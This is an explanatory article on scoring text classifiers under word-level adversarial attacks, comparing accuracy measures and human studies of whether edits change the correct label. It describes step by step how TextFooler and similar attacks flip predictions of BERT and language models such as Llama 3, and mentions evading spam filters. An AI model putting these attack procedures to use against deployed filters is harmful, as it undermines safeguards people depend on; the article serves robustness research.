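# Exact-match, human-filtered and counterfactual accuracy as measures of text classifier robustness

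## Word-level attacks and how accuracy is measured under them

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, news sorters and the standard research example, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers train such a model on labelled reviews and then report its accuracy, the share of unseen reviews on which its label matches the one in the dataset.

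That figure applies to reviews as people wrote them, and it can fall sharply when someone edits the reviews to fool the classifier. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give this one-sentence review as an example: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A small recurrent neural network correctly labelled it negative. A program then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the network labelled the result positive, although the sentence was just as negative as before.

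A word-level attack searches for word replacements that change a classifier's prediction while supposedly leaving the meaning intact. Researchers score a classifier's resistance to these attacks in several ways, including exact-match, human-filtered and counterfactual accuracy, though the names vary from paper to paper. These scores can differ for the same classifier and the same edits, and it is not obvious that any of them indicates how well the classifier would resist an attacker who studies it first.

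### How TextFooler edits a review

Jin and colleagues named their program TextFooler. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla-language classifiers, still lists it as a standard baseline. TextFooler treats the classifier as a black box. The attacker cannot see the weights or training data but can submit any text and get the predicted label and confidence scores.

The attack begins by ranking the words of the review. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened sentence, and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If $F_Y(X)$ is the score that the classifier gives to the correct label $Y$ of sentence $X$, the importance of a word $w$ is

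$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$$

where $X \setminus w$ is the sentence without that word. When the deletion alone flips the prediction, the attack adds the rise in the score of the new label. It then strikes out stop words, function words such as "the" and "when". TextAttack, an open-source Python library that reimplements published attacks, has "not" on its stop list for TextFooler, so the attack cannot reverse a review by replacing that word. The ranking does most of the work. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, a pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters, using the Movie Review dataset (MR), a collection of single-sentence reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under the full attack, but only to 68.3% when the program replaced the same share of words at random.

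The attack then collects up to 50 candidate replacements for the top-ranked word by finding its neighbours among word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Ordinary word vectors tend to put "good" near "bad" because the two occur in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses vectors designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Jin and colleagues state a minimum similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, but the developers of TextAttack found 0.5 in the released code.

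Two constraints filter the candidate words. A part-of-speech tagger discards words of a different class, which partly protects the grammar, although TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The attack then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into a single vector, to check that the new sentence stays close in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "expressive" becomes "affective" with this check and "diction" without it. However, the attack compares each new sentence with the version it has already edited, not with the original, so small changes in meaning can add up. TextAttack's implementation also skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words, including the 12-word review about contrived situations.

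The attack now queries the classifier with every surviving candidate. If any changes the prediction, the attack picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score of the correct label the most and moves to the next word in the ranking. If it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the prediction, it has failed on that review.

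This is a greedy search because it never undoes a replacement. The example review has eight words that are not stop words. With up to 50 candidates for each, plus the option of leaving the word alone, the sentence has up to 46 trillion possible versions. TextFooler tries very few of them. On average, it made 166 queries per text against BERT on MR and 1,134 on the much longer reviews in the IMDB dataset.

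### Three formulas

Suppose a test set has $n$ texts. The classifier labels $C$ of them correctly before any editing, and the attack finds a prediction-changing edit for $S$ of those $C$. Texts that the classifier gets wrong from the start need no attack. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C - S}{n}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{C}$$

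TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a case with 200 film reviews. The classifier labelled 157 correctly, the attack flipped 128 of these, and 29 withstood it. Clean accuracy was therefore 157/200, or 78.5%, accuracy under attack 29/200, or 14.5%, and the success rate 128/157, or 81.5%. (That attack misspells words and does not replace them, but the arithmetic is the same.)

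Any two of the three numbers fix the remaining one:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) defines the success rate by this equation. Other papers define it in words, and their definitions sometimes differ. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides the number of texts successfully perturbed by the number attempted. Jin and colleagues describe dividing wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", but their published figures match the equation above. The table gives accuracies from Jin and colleagues for TextFooler, with the success rates calculated from them.

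| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% |
| BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% |
| Recurrent network, MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

An attack's success rate does not show how accurate the classifier was before the attack. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% and one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 30% both yield a success rate of 50%, but most users would prefer the first.

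The attack still works on larger models. Belde and colleagues used the same kind of procedure against Meta's Llama 3 on IMDB, ranking words by deletion and then replacing them with dictionary synonyms. Clean accuracy was 92% and the attack's success rate was 98%, which leaves an accuracy under attack of about 2%. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) points out that a language model used as a classifier may give an answer outside the label list, which makes it less clear what counts as a changed prediction.

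These numbers depend on the attack and its constraints as well as the classifier. Li and colleagues capped the number of candidates per word, the share of words an attack could change and the number of queries, and set a minimum sentence similarity. Under the same limits, one BERT model trained to sort news items by topic had an accuracy of 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. The constraints matter even more than the choice of attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, kept TextFooler's search but required closer similarity and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate against BERT on MR dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%.

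A failed search also doesn't prove that no successful edit exists. When Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm but kept its constraints, the attack's success rate on MR rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, though it needed about forty times as many queries. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under a perfect search of the same space.

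### The label-invariance assumption

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate both take it for granted that the original label is still the right answer after the edit. Let $O(x)$ stand for the label that people would give to a text $x$. The label-invariance assumption is that

$$O(x') = O(x)$$

for every edited text $x'$ that the attack's constraints allow.

The assumption that a small change leaves the correct label intact comes from research on images, where it is fairly safe. An attack on an image classifier may alter every pixel, but each by too little to notice, so a picture of a panda still looks like a panda. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this assumption and show where it fails. Working with handwritten digits, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also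 edited digits by hand while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. At a distance of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, 26% of these edits changed the label that people gave; at 0.4, 88% did. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under all changes up to 0.4, measured against the original labels. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, because it kept giving the original labels, as guaranteed, after the edits had made them wrong.

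Pixel changes can be imperceptible, but readers can always notice a word-level edit because even the smallest one replaces a whole word. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that visual similarity is enough to preserve an image's label, while attacks on text must separately require that the label stay the same. Without this requirement, they note, an attacker could simply replace "amazing" with "awful" and count the sentiment classifier's changed prediction as a success. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, make the same point about changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, since a classifier should then change its answer. They regard changing a few letters as much less risky, because readers can usually recover the intended word.

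TextFooler's constraints are meant to rule such cases out, but they estimate similarity automatically and let some through. Morris and colleagues found a review in MR that praised three film-makers who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the new version negative.

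Even a perfect paraphrase can change the correct label in some tasks. Morris and colleagues give the example of telling Modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. In sentiment classification, edits preserve the label more often than not. Raters working for Jin and colleagues gave original and edited MR sentences the same label in 92% of cases, but the rate depends heavily on the attack and on how researchers ask the question.

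Current work still makes this assumption. *S-GBT* (2026), which seeks mathematical guarantees against word substitution, requires the prediction to stay at the original label for every combination of replacements drawn from each word's nearest neighbours. If the neighbours of "riveting" and "romantic" include "baffling" and "sappy", a classifier that meets this requirement must still label the review positive after those substitutions, much as the guaranteed digit classifier kept predicting 3.

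### Live attacks, fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The accuracies in the table come from live attacks, in which the program queried the classifier under evaluation and used its responses to choose each edit. Researchers can instead make adversarial examples once, usually by attacking other models, and reuse them as a fixed test set for every classifier. Xu and colleagues tested BERT this way, using reviews edited to fool three older networks.

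A classifier can score much higher on edits made to fool other models than on edits made to fool it. Jin and colleagues gave BERT the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, and it labelled 90.2% correctly. On reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, it scored 87.9%. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly, its accuracy was 13.6%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the first two cover only successful edits and the third covers all test reviews. But TextFooler had fooled both networks on nearly every IMDB review they originally labelled correctly, so this selection can explain very little of the gap of about 75 points.

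Researchers still use fixed test sets despite this because human judgement is expensive. A live attack produces new texts for each classifier, and people cannot easily check the labels every time. With a fixed set, they can check a few thousand edited texts once. A fixed set also tests all classifiers on the same examples, but those examples are not adapted to the classifier being tested.

A live attack is still weaker than an adaptive one, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes as an attack that the adversary constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model (the agreed terms on what an attacker may know and change). TextFooler responds to a classifier's scores but runs the same routine against every classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would rewrite the routine to suit the defence. For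 instance, Li and colleagues note that most defences with mathematical guarantees assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. An attacker who has read the description of such a defence can take synonyms from another source.

The 2018 paper also recommends running many attacks and keeping the most damaging one for each item, so that an item counts as correct only if the classifier withstands them all. This is a stricter test than any single attack, but a collection of old attacks is still not an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, mostly for image classifiers, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning to each defence.

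### Two questions that separate the three measures

BERT classifies the motorbike review as negative, which doesn't match the original label but is quite possibly correct for the edited text. To score this prediction, a researcher has to decide whether the correct label is the one the review had before the edit or the one people would give it now. The researcher also has to decide whether the test should include edited texts whose labels have changed or become unclear.

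Exact-match accuracy is the share of outputs identical to a reference answer. Under attack, that reference is normally the original label, so the motorbike review counts as an error. Human-filtered accuracy is accuracy on the texts that remain after people remove those whose label changed or became unclear, as in the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). The motorbike review would probably be removed. Counterfactual accuracy is accuracy on edited texts scored against their own new labels, which may or may not differ from the originals. If people now read the motorbike review as negative, BERT's prediction counts as correct.

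## Exact-match accuracy

BERT's last layer, the classification head, produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. This prediction is always a single label that researchers can compare directly with the original label, so for BERT, exact-match accuracy under attack is the same as accuracy under attack. Large language models such as Llama 3 usually answer in text, so researchers have to decide which text counts as the correct answer, and the score depends on that decision.

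### Matching labels, structures and sets

In its simplest sense, exact match compares a generated answer with the gold label, the label in the dataset, character by character. Let $a_i$ be the answer to text $i$, $y_i$ its gold label, and $N$ a function that removes differences the researcher considers irrelevant, such as capital letters. Then

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[N(a_i) = N(y_i)\right]$$

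where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

In semantic parsing, which translates a question into a formal query, exact match compares whole queries. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, use the example question "what are the major river in ohio". The correct query requires the result to be a river, to be major, and to be in Ohio. When "main" replaced "major", all three parsers in the study dropped the "major" condition. Exact match counts each of these queries as wrong, although the other two conditions were right.

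A query can also fail this test even if it is equivalent to the gold query. Given a reworded request for jobs that use SQL, two of the parsers listed the SQL condition twice. The repetition doesn't change which jobs qualify, but it keeps the query from matching the gold one. Some researchers avoid this problem by running both queries and comparing the results. Huang and colleagues suspect that this difference in scoring explains why a training method that helped in earlier work brought no significant gain in theirs.

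Exact-match accuracy also depends on the output notation. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested small language models as parsers with several output formats. Renaming the building blocks of one format, with no other change and no attacker involved, lowered exact match by 10.6 points on a Qwen model and 3.2 points on LFM2.

In multi-label tasks, a text can carry several labels, such as "comedy" and "romance", and a prediction is an exact match only if the whole set is right. A classifier that decided on ten tags independently, each with 95% accuracy, would get all ten right on only about 60% of texts ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). An attacker needs to flip only one tag to spoil the match. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) applies the same standard to lists of extracted facts. One model listed a musician's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer", and the whole entry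 failed because the source text did not contain "American".

### From a generated answer to a label

Scoring a language model as a classifier takes four steps: prompting, decoding, normalising and comparing. The prompt states the task and usually the form of the answer. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used word replacements to attack two small language models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Its sentiment prompt tells the model to answer 0 for a negative sentence and 1 for a positive one, and to "only respond with 0 or 1".

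In decoding, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The researcher can take the most probable token at each step or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Random draws can make an attack look stronger than it is. If a model gave a random wrong answer once in a hundred draws, an attacker who tried a hundred harmless edits would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

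Normalising removes irrelevant differences before the comparison, and papers do it in widely different ways. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models review formal mathematics, trims surrounding spaces, converts the response to lower case and accepts it only if the whole of it is then one of the two labels. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a comparison of English and Bengali performance, accepts any response that begins with the expected answer. The most lenient procedure here is from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions. It looks for an option letter after a word meaning "answer", then for one standing alone at the end, and otherwise takes the first one standing alone anywhere in the text.

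Researchers can also skip the generated answer and pick the label to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid \text{prompt}, x')$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the list of labels and $x'$ is the edited text. This method always yields a label from the list, so no answer is misformatted. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and the chosen label may differ from the answer the model would have written. It is also harder to use with models that write out their reasoning first, because the probabilities matter only at the point where the model gives its answer. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) had this problem with models that rate outputs from 1 to 5. Their reasoning often contained other digits, so the researchers had to search for a marker such as "Score:" before reading the probabilities.

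A classifier's output method can change its measured robustness. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked two versions of Meta's OPT models on IMDB, one with a classification head and one that had to produce the label word from its whole vocabulary. With a head, the smallest model was more accurate before the attack (90.7% versus 86.2%) but less accurate under it (62.2% versus 66.4%). At 13 billion parameters, the two versions were within about 1.5 points of each other both before and under attack. The output method affects the attack as well as the scoring, because the attack uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. Yang and colleagues think that a head makes the best direction of attack easier to find.

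### A different answer with the same judgement

Suppose a language model answers "Negative" to the original version of the earlier review about contrived situations, but words its answer differently after TextFooler edits the review. The table shows how three matching rules score some possible answers. All three ignore capital letters and count an answer without a readable label as wrong.

| Answer to the edited review | Entire answer must match | Answer must begin with the label | First label word anywhere |
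|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | right | right | right |
| Negative. | wrong | right | right |
| The review is negative. | wrong | wrong | right |
| Not positive at all: it is negative. | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| I can't help with this text. | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Four of these answers express the same judgement, but only one passes the strictest rule. Under that rule, the edit would count as a successful attack even if it only made the model add a full stop to its answer. The refusal expresses no judgement, although the model might still assign more probability to "negative" than to any other label.

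Researchers also disagree about what to do with unreadable answers. *LeanReviewBench* and *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) count them as errors. *ABCD* (2026) replaces a missing answer with a random one. Liang and colleagues exclude texts that the model refuses to classify. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 attacked reviews right and 10 wrong, and refuses the other 10. Its accuracy is 80% if refusals count as errors, 85% on average if a random choice between two labels replaces them, and 88.9% if the researcher excludes them.

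Unreadable answers are rare on ordinary inputs. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found no extractable option in 5,237 of 345,600 multiple-choice responses (1.5%). That rate may not apply to a live attack, which tries many edits of each text and stops at the first success. If unreadable answers such as refusals count as successes, the search can stop at an edit that only causes one, so they could make up a much larger share of the attack's successes than of ordinary answers.

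Some of these failures matter in practice. If a spam filter's software can read only "0" or "1", an attacker who provokes any other answer may get a message through. But this weakness is different from mistaking spam for ordinary mail, and a better parser may be enough to fix it. *Script Fragmentation and Format* therefore reports exact match alongside a response error rate, which is the share of responses that do not begin with a valid answer. A high rate under attack would indicate that much of the lost accuracy comes from the form of the answers.

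### Standard, perturbation and robust accuracy

Exact-match scores also depend on which questions are counted, even when every output is readable. Huang and colleagues edited the questions in three semantic-parsing datasets by inserting, deleting and replacing words, reordering sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back. They computed three versions of exact match. Standard accuracy is the share of original questions that a parser parses correctly. Perturbation accuracy is the same share for the edited questions. Robust accuracy is also the share of edited questions parsed correctly, but it counts only those whose originals the parser got right.

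For edited question $i$, let $b_i$ be 1 if the parser was right before the edit and $d_i$ be 1 if it is right afterwards. With $m$ edited questions,

$$\text{perturbation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{m}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The table gives the overall results on ATIS, a dataset of questions about flights.

| Parser | Standard accuracy | Perturbation accuracy | Robust accuracy |
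|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 70.7% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| Coarse2Fine | 85.1% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| TranX | 78.5% | 64.9% | 83.1% |

Coarse2Fine beats Seq2Seq by 11 points in perturbation accuracy but by only 1 point in robust accuracy, where TranX is slightly ahead of both. Most of Coarse2Fine's lead came from questions that the other parsers could not parse even before the edit. Robust accuracy excludes these because it counts only the questions that a parser got right before the edit. This isolates the damage done by editing, but it also tests each parser on a different set of questions, and the weakest parser only on those that were easy for it.

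Robust accuracy resembles one minus the attack success rate because both have the same kind of denominator, and neither shows overall accuracy. Unlike an attacker, Huang and colleagues did not search for the edits that would most harm each parser's performance.

The term "robust accuracy" can mislead anyone who quotes these figures. Huang and colleagues' written description says it counts questions that a parser gets right before the edit and wrong afterwards, which is the opposite of their formula, but their published numbers fit the formula. In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) use the term for the share of all adversarial examples on which the output equals the original label, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues call perturbation accuracy.

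### Scoring rules in recent attacks on language models

The example prompt from Lin and colleagues tells the model to respond with "positive" or "negative". They count an attack as successful if the output was right before the edit and differs from the original label afterwards. Taken literally, this definition counts a refusal after the edit as a successful attack. Llama 2's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 92.2% to 30.4% under their strongest attack, which combines changes to characters, words and sentences. The 30.4% figure does not separate wrong judgements from answers that give neither label.

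*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The attack replaces words with synonyms, using a group of smaller classifiers to prepare the edited texts, and then tries up to ten versions of each text on the target model. For Yelp reviews that the model first classified correctly, the paper reports success rates of 65.0% against Llama 3, 72.9% against Mistral and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. It gives neither the prompt nor the rule for turning answers into labels, so another team could not be sure of reproducing the scores.

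Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They mapped each model's free-text answer to a class label and attacked only texts that the model had first classified correctly. Their attack is broader than a word-level attack because another language model rewrites the whole message.

Liang and colleagues specify the output format most fully, but they define an adversarial example as one that changes the model's first prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. Under that definition, a switch from one wrong label to another would count as a success. This matters on the Yahoo dataset of questions in ten topics, where Qwen2.5, without task-specific training, got only 23.7% of the original questions right and the reported attack success rate was 93.5%. Liang and colleagues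 describe the success rate as the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples" but don't say whether it includes texts that were wrong from the start.

Even when an attack uses class scores directly, so that no output text has to be interpreted, its success rate can be calculated with different denominators. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) evaluates TextFooler but divides successes by all test items instead of those initially classified correctly. By that formula, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR would be 74.5% instead of 86.6%.

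### The original label as the reference

Despite these problems, exact match has advantages. Once the rule is fixed, two teams scoring the same outputs get the same result, and nobody has to read the texts. A live attack needs a verdict after every query, so it could hardly rely on human readers. Another language model can also judge outputs automatically, but it isn't always more accurate. In the multilingual self-evaluation study, exact match replaced an automated judge for multiple-choice questions after human checks showed that the judge accepted too many answers. Extraction rules can also be quite reliable. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports 98.5% correct extraction in a manual check of 200 responses.

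The main problem is the reference answer, and better parsing cannot fix it. When an edit changes the correct label and the classifier follows that change, as BERT may have done with the motorbike review, its prediction is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues print an IMDB review in which their attack changed "good" performances to "adequate" ones and an "engaging" story to an "implicate" one. BERT's prediction went from positive to negative and the attack counted as a success, although some readers might also find the edited review less than positive.

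Suppose a share $c$ of the edited texts have a new correct label. A perfect classifier, one that always agrees with human readers, then has an exact-match accuracy of $1 - c$. A classifier that never reacts to edits keeps its original accuracy, which could be higher. The size of $c$ depends on the attack, but in a live attack the problem gets worse as classifiers improve. A live attack on a perfect classifier can succeed only through edits that change the correct label, so every recorded success would be a scoring error.

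Huang and colleagues do not count it as an error when a parser changes its output because an edit changed the question's meaning, and they asked crowd workers to remove such cases from three of their six kinds of edit. The workers kept 83% of the questions with replaced content words and 61% of the reordered questions. Perturbation accuracy in their study is therefore partly a human-filtered measure, even though each comparison uses exact match.

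## How often word substitutions change the correct label

Several research teams have shown edited texts to people to find out how often the correct label changes. For TextFooler alone, their results range from a changed label in a few percent of texts to a changed meaning in about 96%. The teams asked different questions, and only some also checked how people did on unedited texts.

### Human error on unedited texts

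Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and service reviews of at most 50 words. They kept only successful edits and recruited 378 adults to read them. Each participant saw five edited and five unedited reviews in random order, one at a time, and labelled each as positive or negative. No participant saw both versions of the same review.

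Participants gave the dataset's original label to 88.78% of the unedited reviews and 71.86% of the edited ones, so the edits reduced agreement by 16.9 points. The paper's introduction treats the full 28.14% disagreement on edited reviews as cases where the edit changed how people classify the text. But participants also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the unedited reviews. Some reviews are mixed, some dataset labels are wrong and some readers are careless, and all of this affects edited reviews too.

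The gap is still not quite the share of reviews whose label changed. Suppose that readers misjudge any review with probability $e$, edited or not, and that the edits reverse the correct label of a share $c$. Readers then give the original label either when it survived and they judge correctly, or when the edit reversed it and they misjudge. Their agreement with the original labels is

$$A = (1-c)(1-e) + ce, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{(1-e) - A}{1 - 2e}$$

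With $e = 0.1122$ and $A = 0.7186$, $c$ is about 22%. $c$ is larger than the gap because some misjudged reviews match the original label by chance.

The formula assumes that edits reverse labels. If the edits instead made some reviews so unclear that readers had to guess, the same gap would mean that 44% of reviews had become that unclear. The table applies the formula to each attack.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Gap to unedited reviews (88.8%) | Estimated reversals |
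|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 1.3 points | 2% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.0 points | 3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.9 points | 4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 6% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 14.0 points | 18% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 17.7 points | 23% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 25.3 points | 33% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 33.4 points | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 33.4 points | 43% |

Without the correction, TextFooler would seem to change 14% of labels instead of about 4%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the first four attacks and unedited reviews. But with only about 210 judgements per attack, they could have missed a true difference of several percentage points.

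Other answers from the same participants suggest that BAE and CLARE mostly changed the meaning of the reviews rather than just garbling the text. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the clarity of these edited reviews at 2.64 and 2.88, slightly above the average of 2.60 for all edited reviews. When they saw the originals alongside, they rated how well the edits preserved the meaning at only 1.7, the lowest score of any attack.

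### Label, meaning and naturalness

An edit can change the meaning of a text without changing its label. In one review, TextFooler replaced "dissatisfied" with "incensed". "Incensed" is stronger, so the meaning changed, but the review is still negative. Studies that count changes in meaning therefore find many more faulty edits than studies that count changes in the correct label.

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits for each attack and dataset and showed crowd workers the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers per pair rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those from an older genetic attack averaged 2.70. The workers often disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten picked the most popular answer.

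The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues used the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk but avoided its ready-made questionnaire on how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports the most extreme figures. Crowd workers judged 100 word replacements from each of four attacks on news items and Yelp reviews. They saw each replacement in a short fragment instead of the whole text, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it preserved the fragment's meaning. The share of replacements scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

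Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts were valid, counting a text as valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the probability that an attack replaces $i$ words, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$, so a text is valid 24% of the time with one replacement, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Averaged over the numbers of replacements the attacks made, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these averages.

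The calculation treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but think the estimate is, if anything, too high, because several small changes may add up to a large one. But acceptable replacements might also cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. If the replacements in each text were either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and every text had the same number of them, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid. In either case, the estimate is a poor guide to how often labels change, because a review with one loose synonym counts as invalid even if it is still plainly negative.

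In a pilot study for *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people judge whole texts, then recalculated each attack's success rate without the edits that people judged to have changed the meaning. TextFooler's success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8%, so about 18% of its successes remained. The share was about 12% for BAE and 56% for A2T, a later attack with stricter constraints.

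None of these meaning ratings has a baseline for human error. Raters compare two versions of a text, and there is no natural unedited control because they would have to compare the original with itself.

Whether a text looks natural is a separate question, and here unedited texts do provide a baseline. Morris and colleagues mixed original MR sentences with versions edited by TextFooler and asked workers whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers called 57.0% of the edited sentences altered, but also 18.6% of the originals. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 60.3% of edited reviews and 21.4% of unedited ones, so the gap was between 38 and 39 points in both studies. Participants in the second study suspected 61.5% of the texts edited by TextFooler, although its edits had hardly any measurable effect on the label. Suspicion matters if a person will read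 the text, as with a phishing email, but it does not make the original label wrong.

### Tasks, text length and the choice of examples

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared several tasks in *TCAB*. They collected 1.5 million successful attacks on three models, using twelve attack methods, some of which change letters instead of words. Crowd workers rated 5,581 of the edited texts for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5, with five workers per text. For two-label tasks, the label counted as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3. By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their labels, with rates from 61.1% to 73.9% depending on the attack method.

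Whether the original label stayed correct depended more on the task than on the attack. About 81% of labels stayed correct in each of three datasets of abusive comments, but only 48% to 52% did in each of three sentiment datasets. One likely reason is that abusive comments often contain several insults. TextFooler changed "You moron" to "tu cretin" in a comment that also called its targets fools and brainless, and the comment was still abusive. Asthana and colleagues also attacked only toxic comments in the abuse datasets, so a worker who rated everything as toxic would have matched the original label every time.

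The workers did not rate any unedited texts, so these figures include an unknown amount of human error, and there are signs that it is large. VIPER, one of the twelve attacks, replaces letters with similar-looking ones, which should rarely change a text's sentiment. Yet by the same rule, only 54% of its texts kept their labels on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review extracts. A median rating of exactly 3 counted as a changed label, so even an unedited lukewarm review could be counted as changed. TextFooler's 43% on SST-2 therefore does not contradict the 85.9% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for the same attack.

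Asthana and colleagues found almost the same share of preserved labels in short and long texts: 50.7% in SST-2, where texts average 19 words, and 52.4% in IMDB, where they average 231. A long review gives readers more clues to its overall sentiment, but an attack on it can also replace more words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words an attack changed and how often readers kept the original label, though edits that changed more words looked more suspicious.

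In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) studied question answering rather than sentiment. They gave machine-learning graduate students 250 examples from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. About a third were unedited, as a baseline, and the rest had been edited by TextFooler in ways that made RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, answer incorrectly. The students answered 85% of the unedited examples correctly and 74% of the edited ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%.

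The raw error on edited examples was 26%, but the gap was only 11 points. By the formula above, this means the edits reversed the correct answer in about 16% of examples. The sample was small, and if one student judged each example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 21 points. Raman and colleagues conclude that their model is more robust than its accuracy under attack suggests. They are probably right, but the difference is modest. The attack lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%, and if 16% of the successful attacks changed the correct answer, rescoring them would raise accuracy under attack by only about four points.

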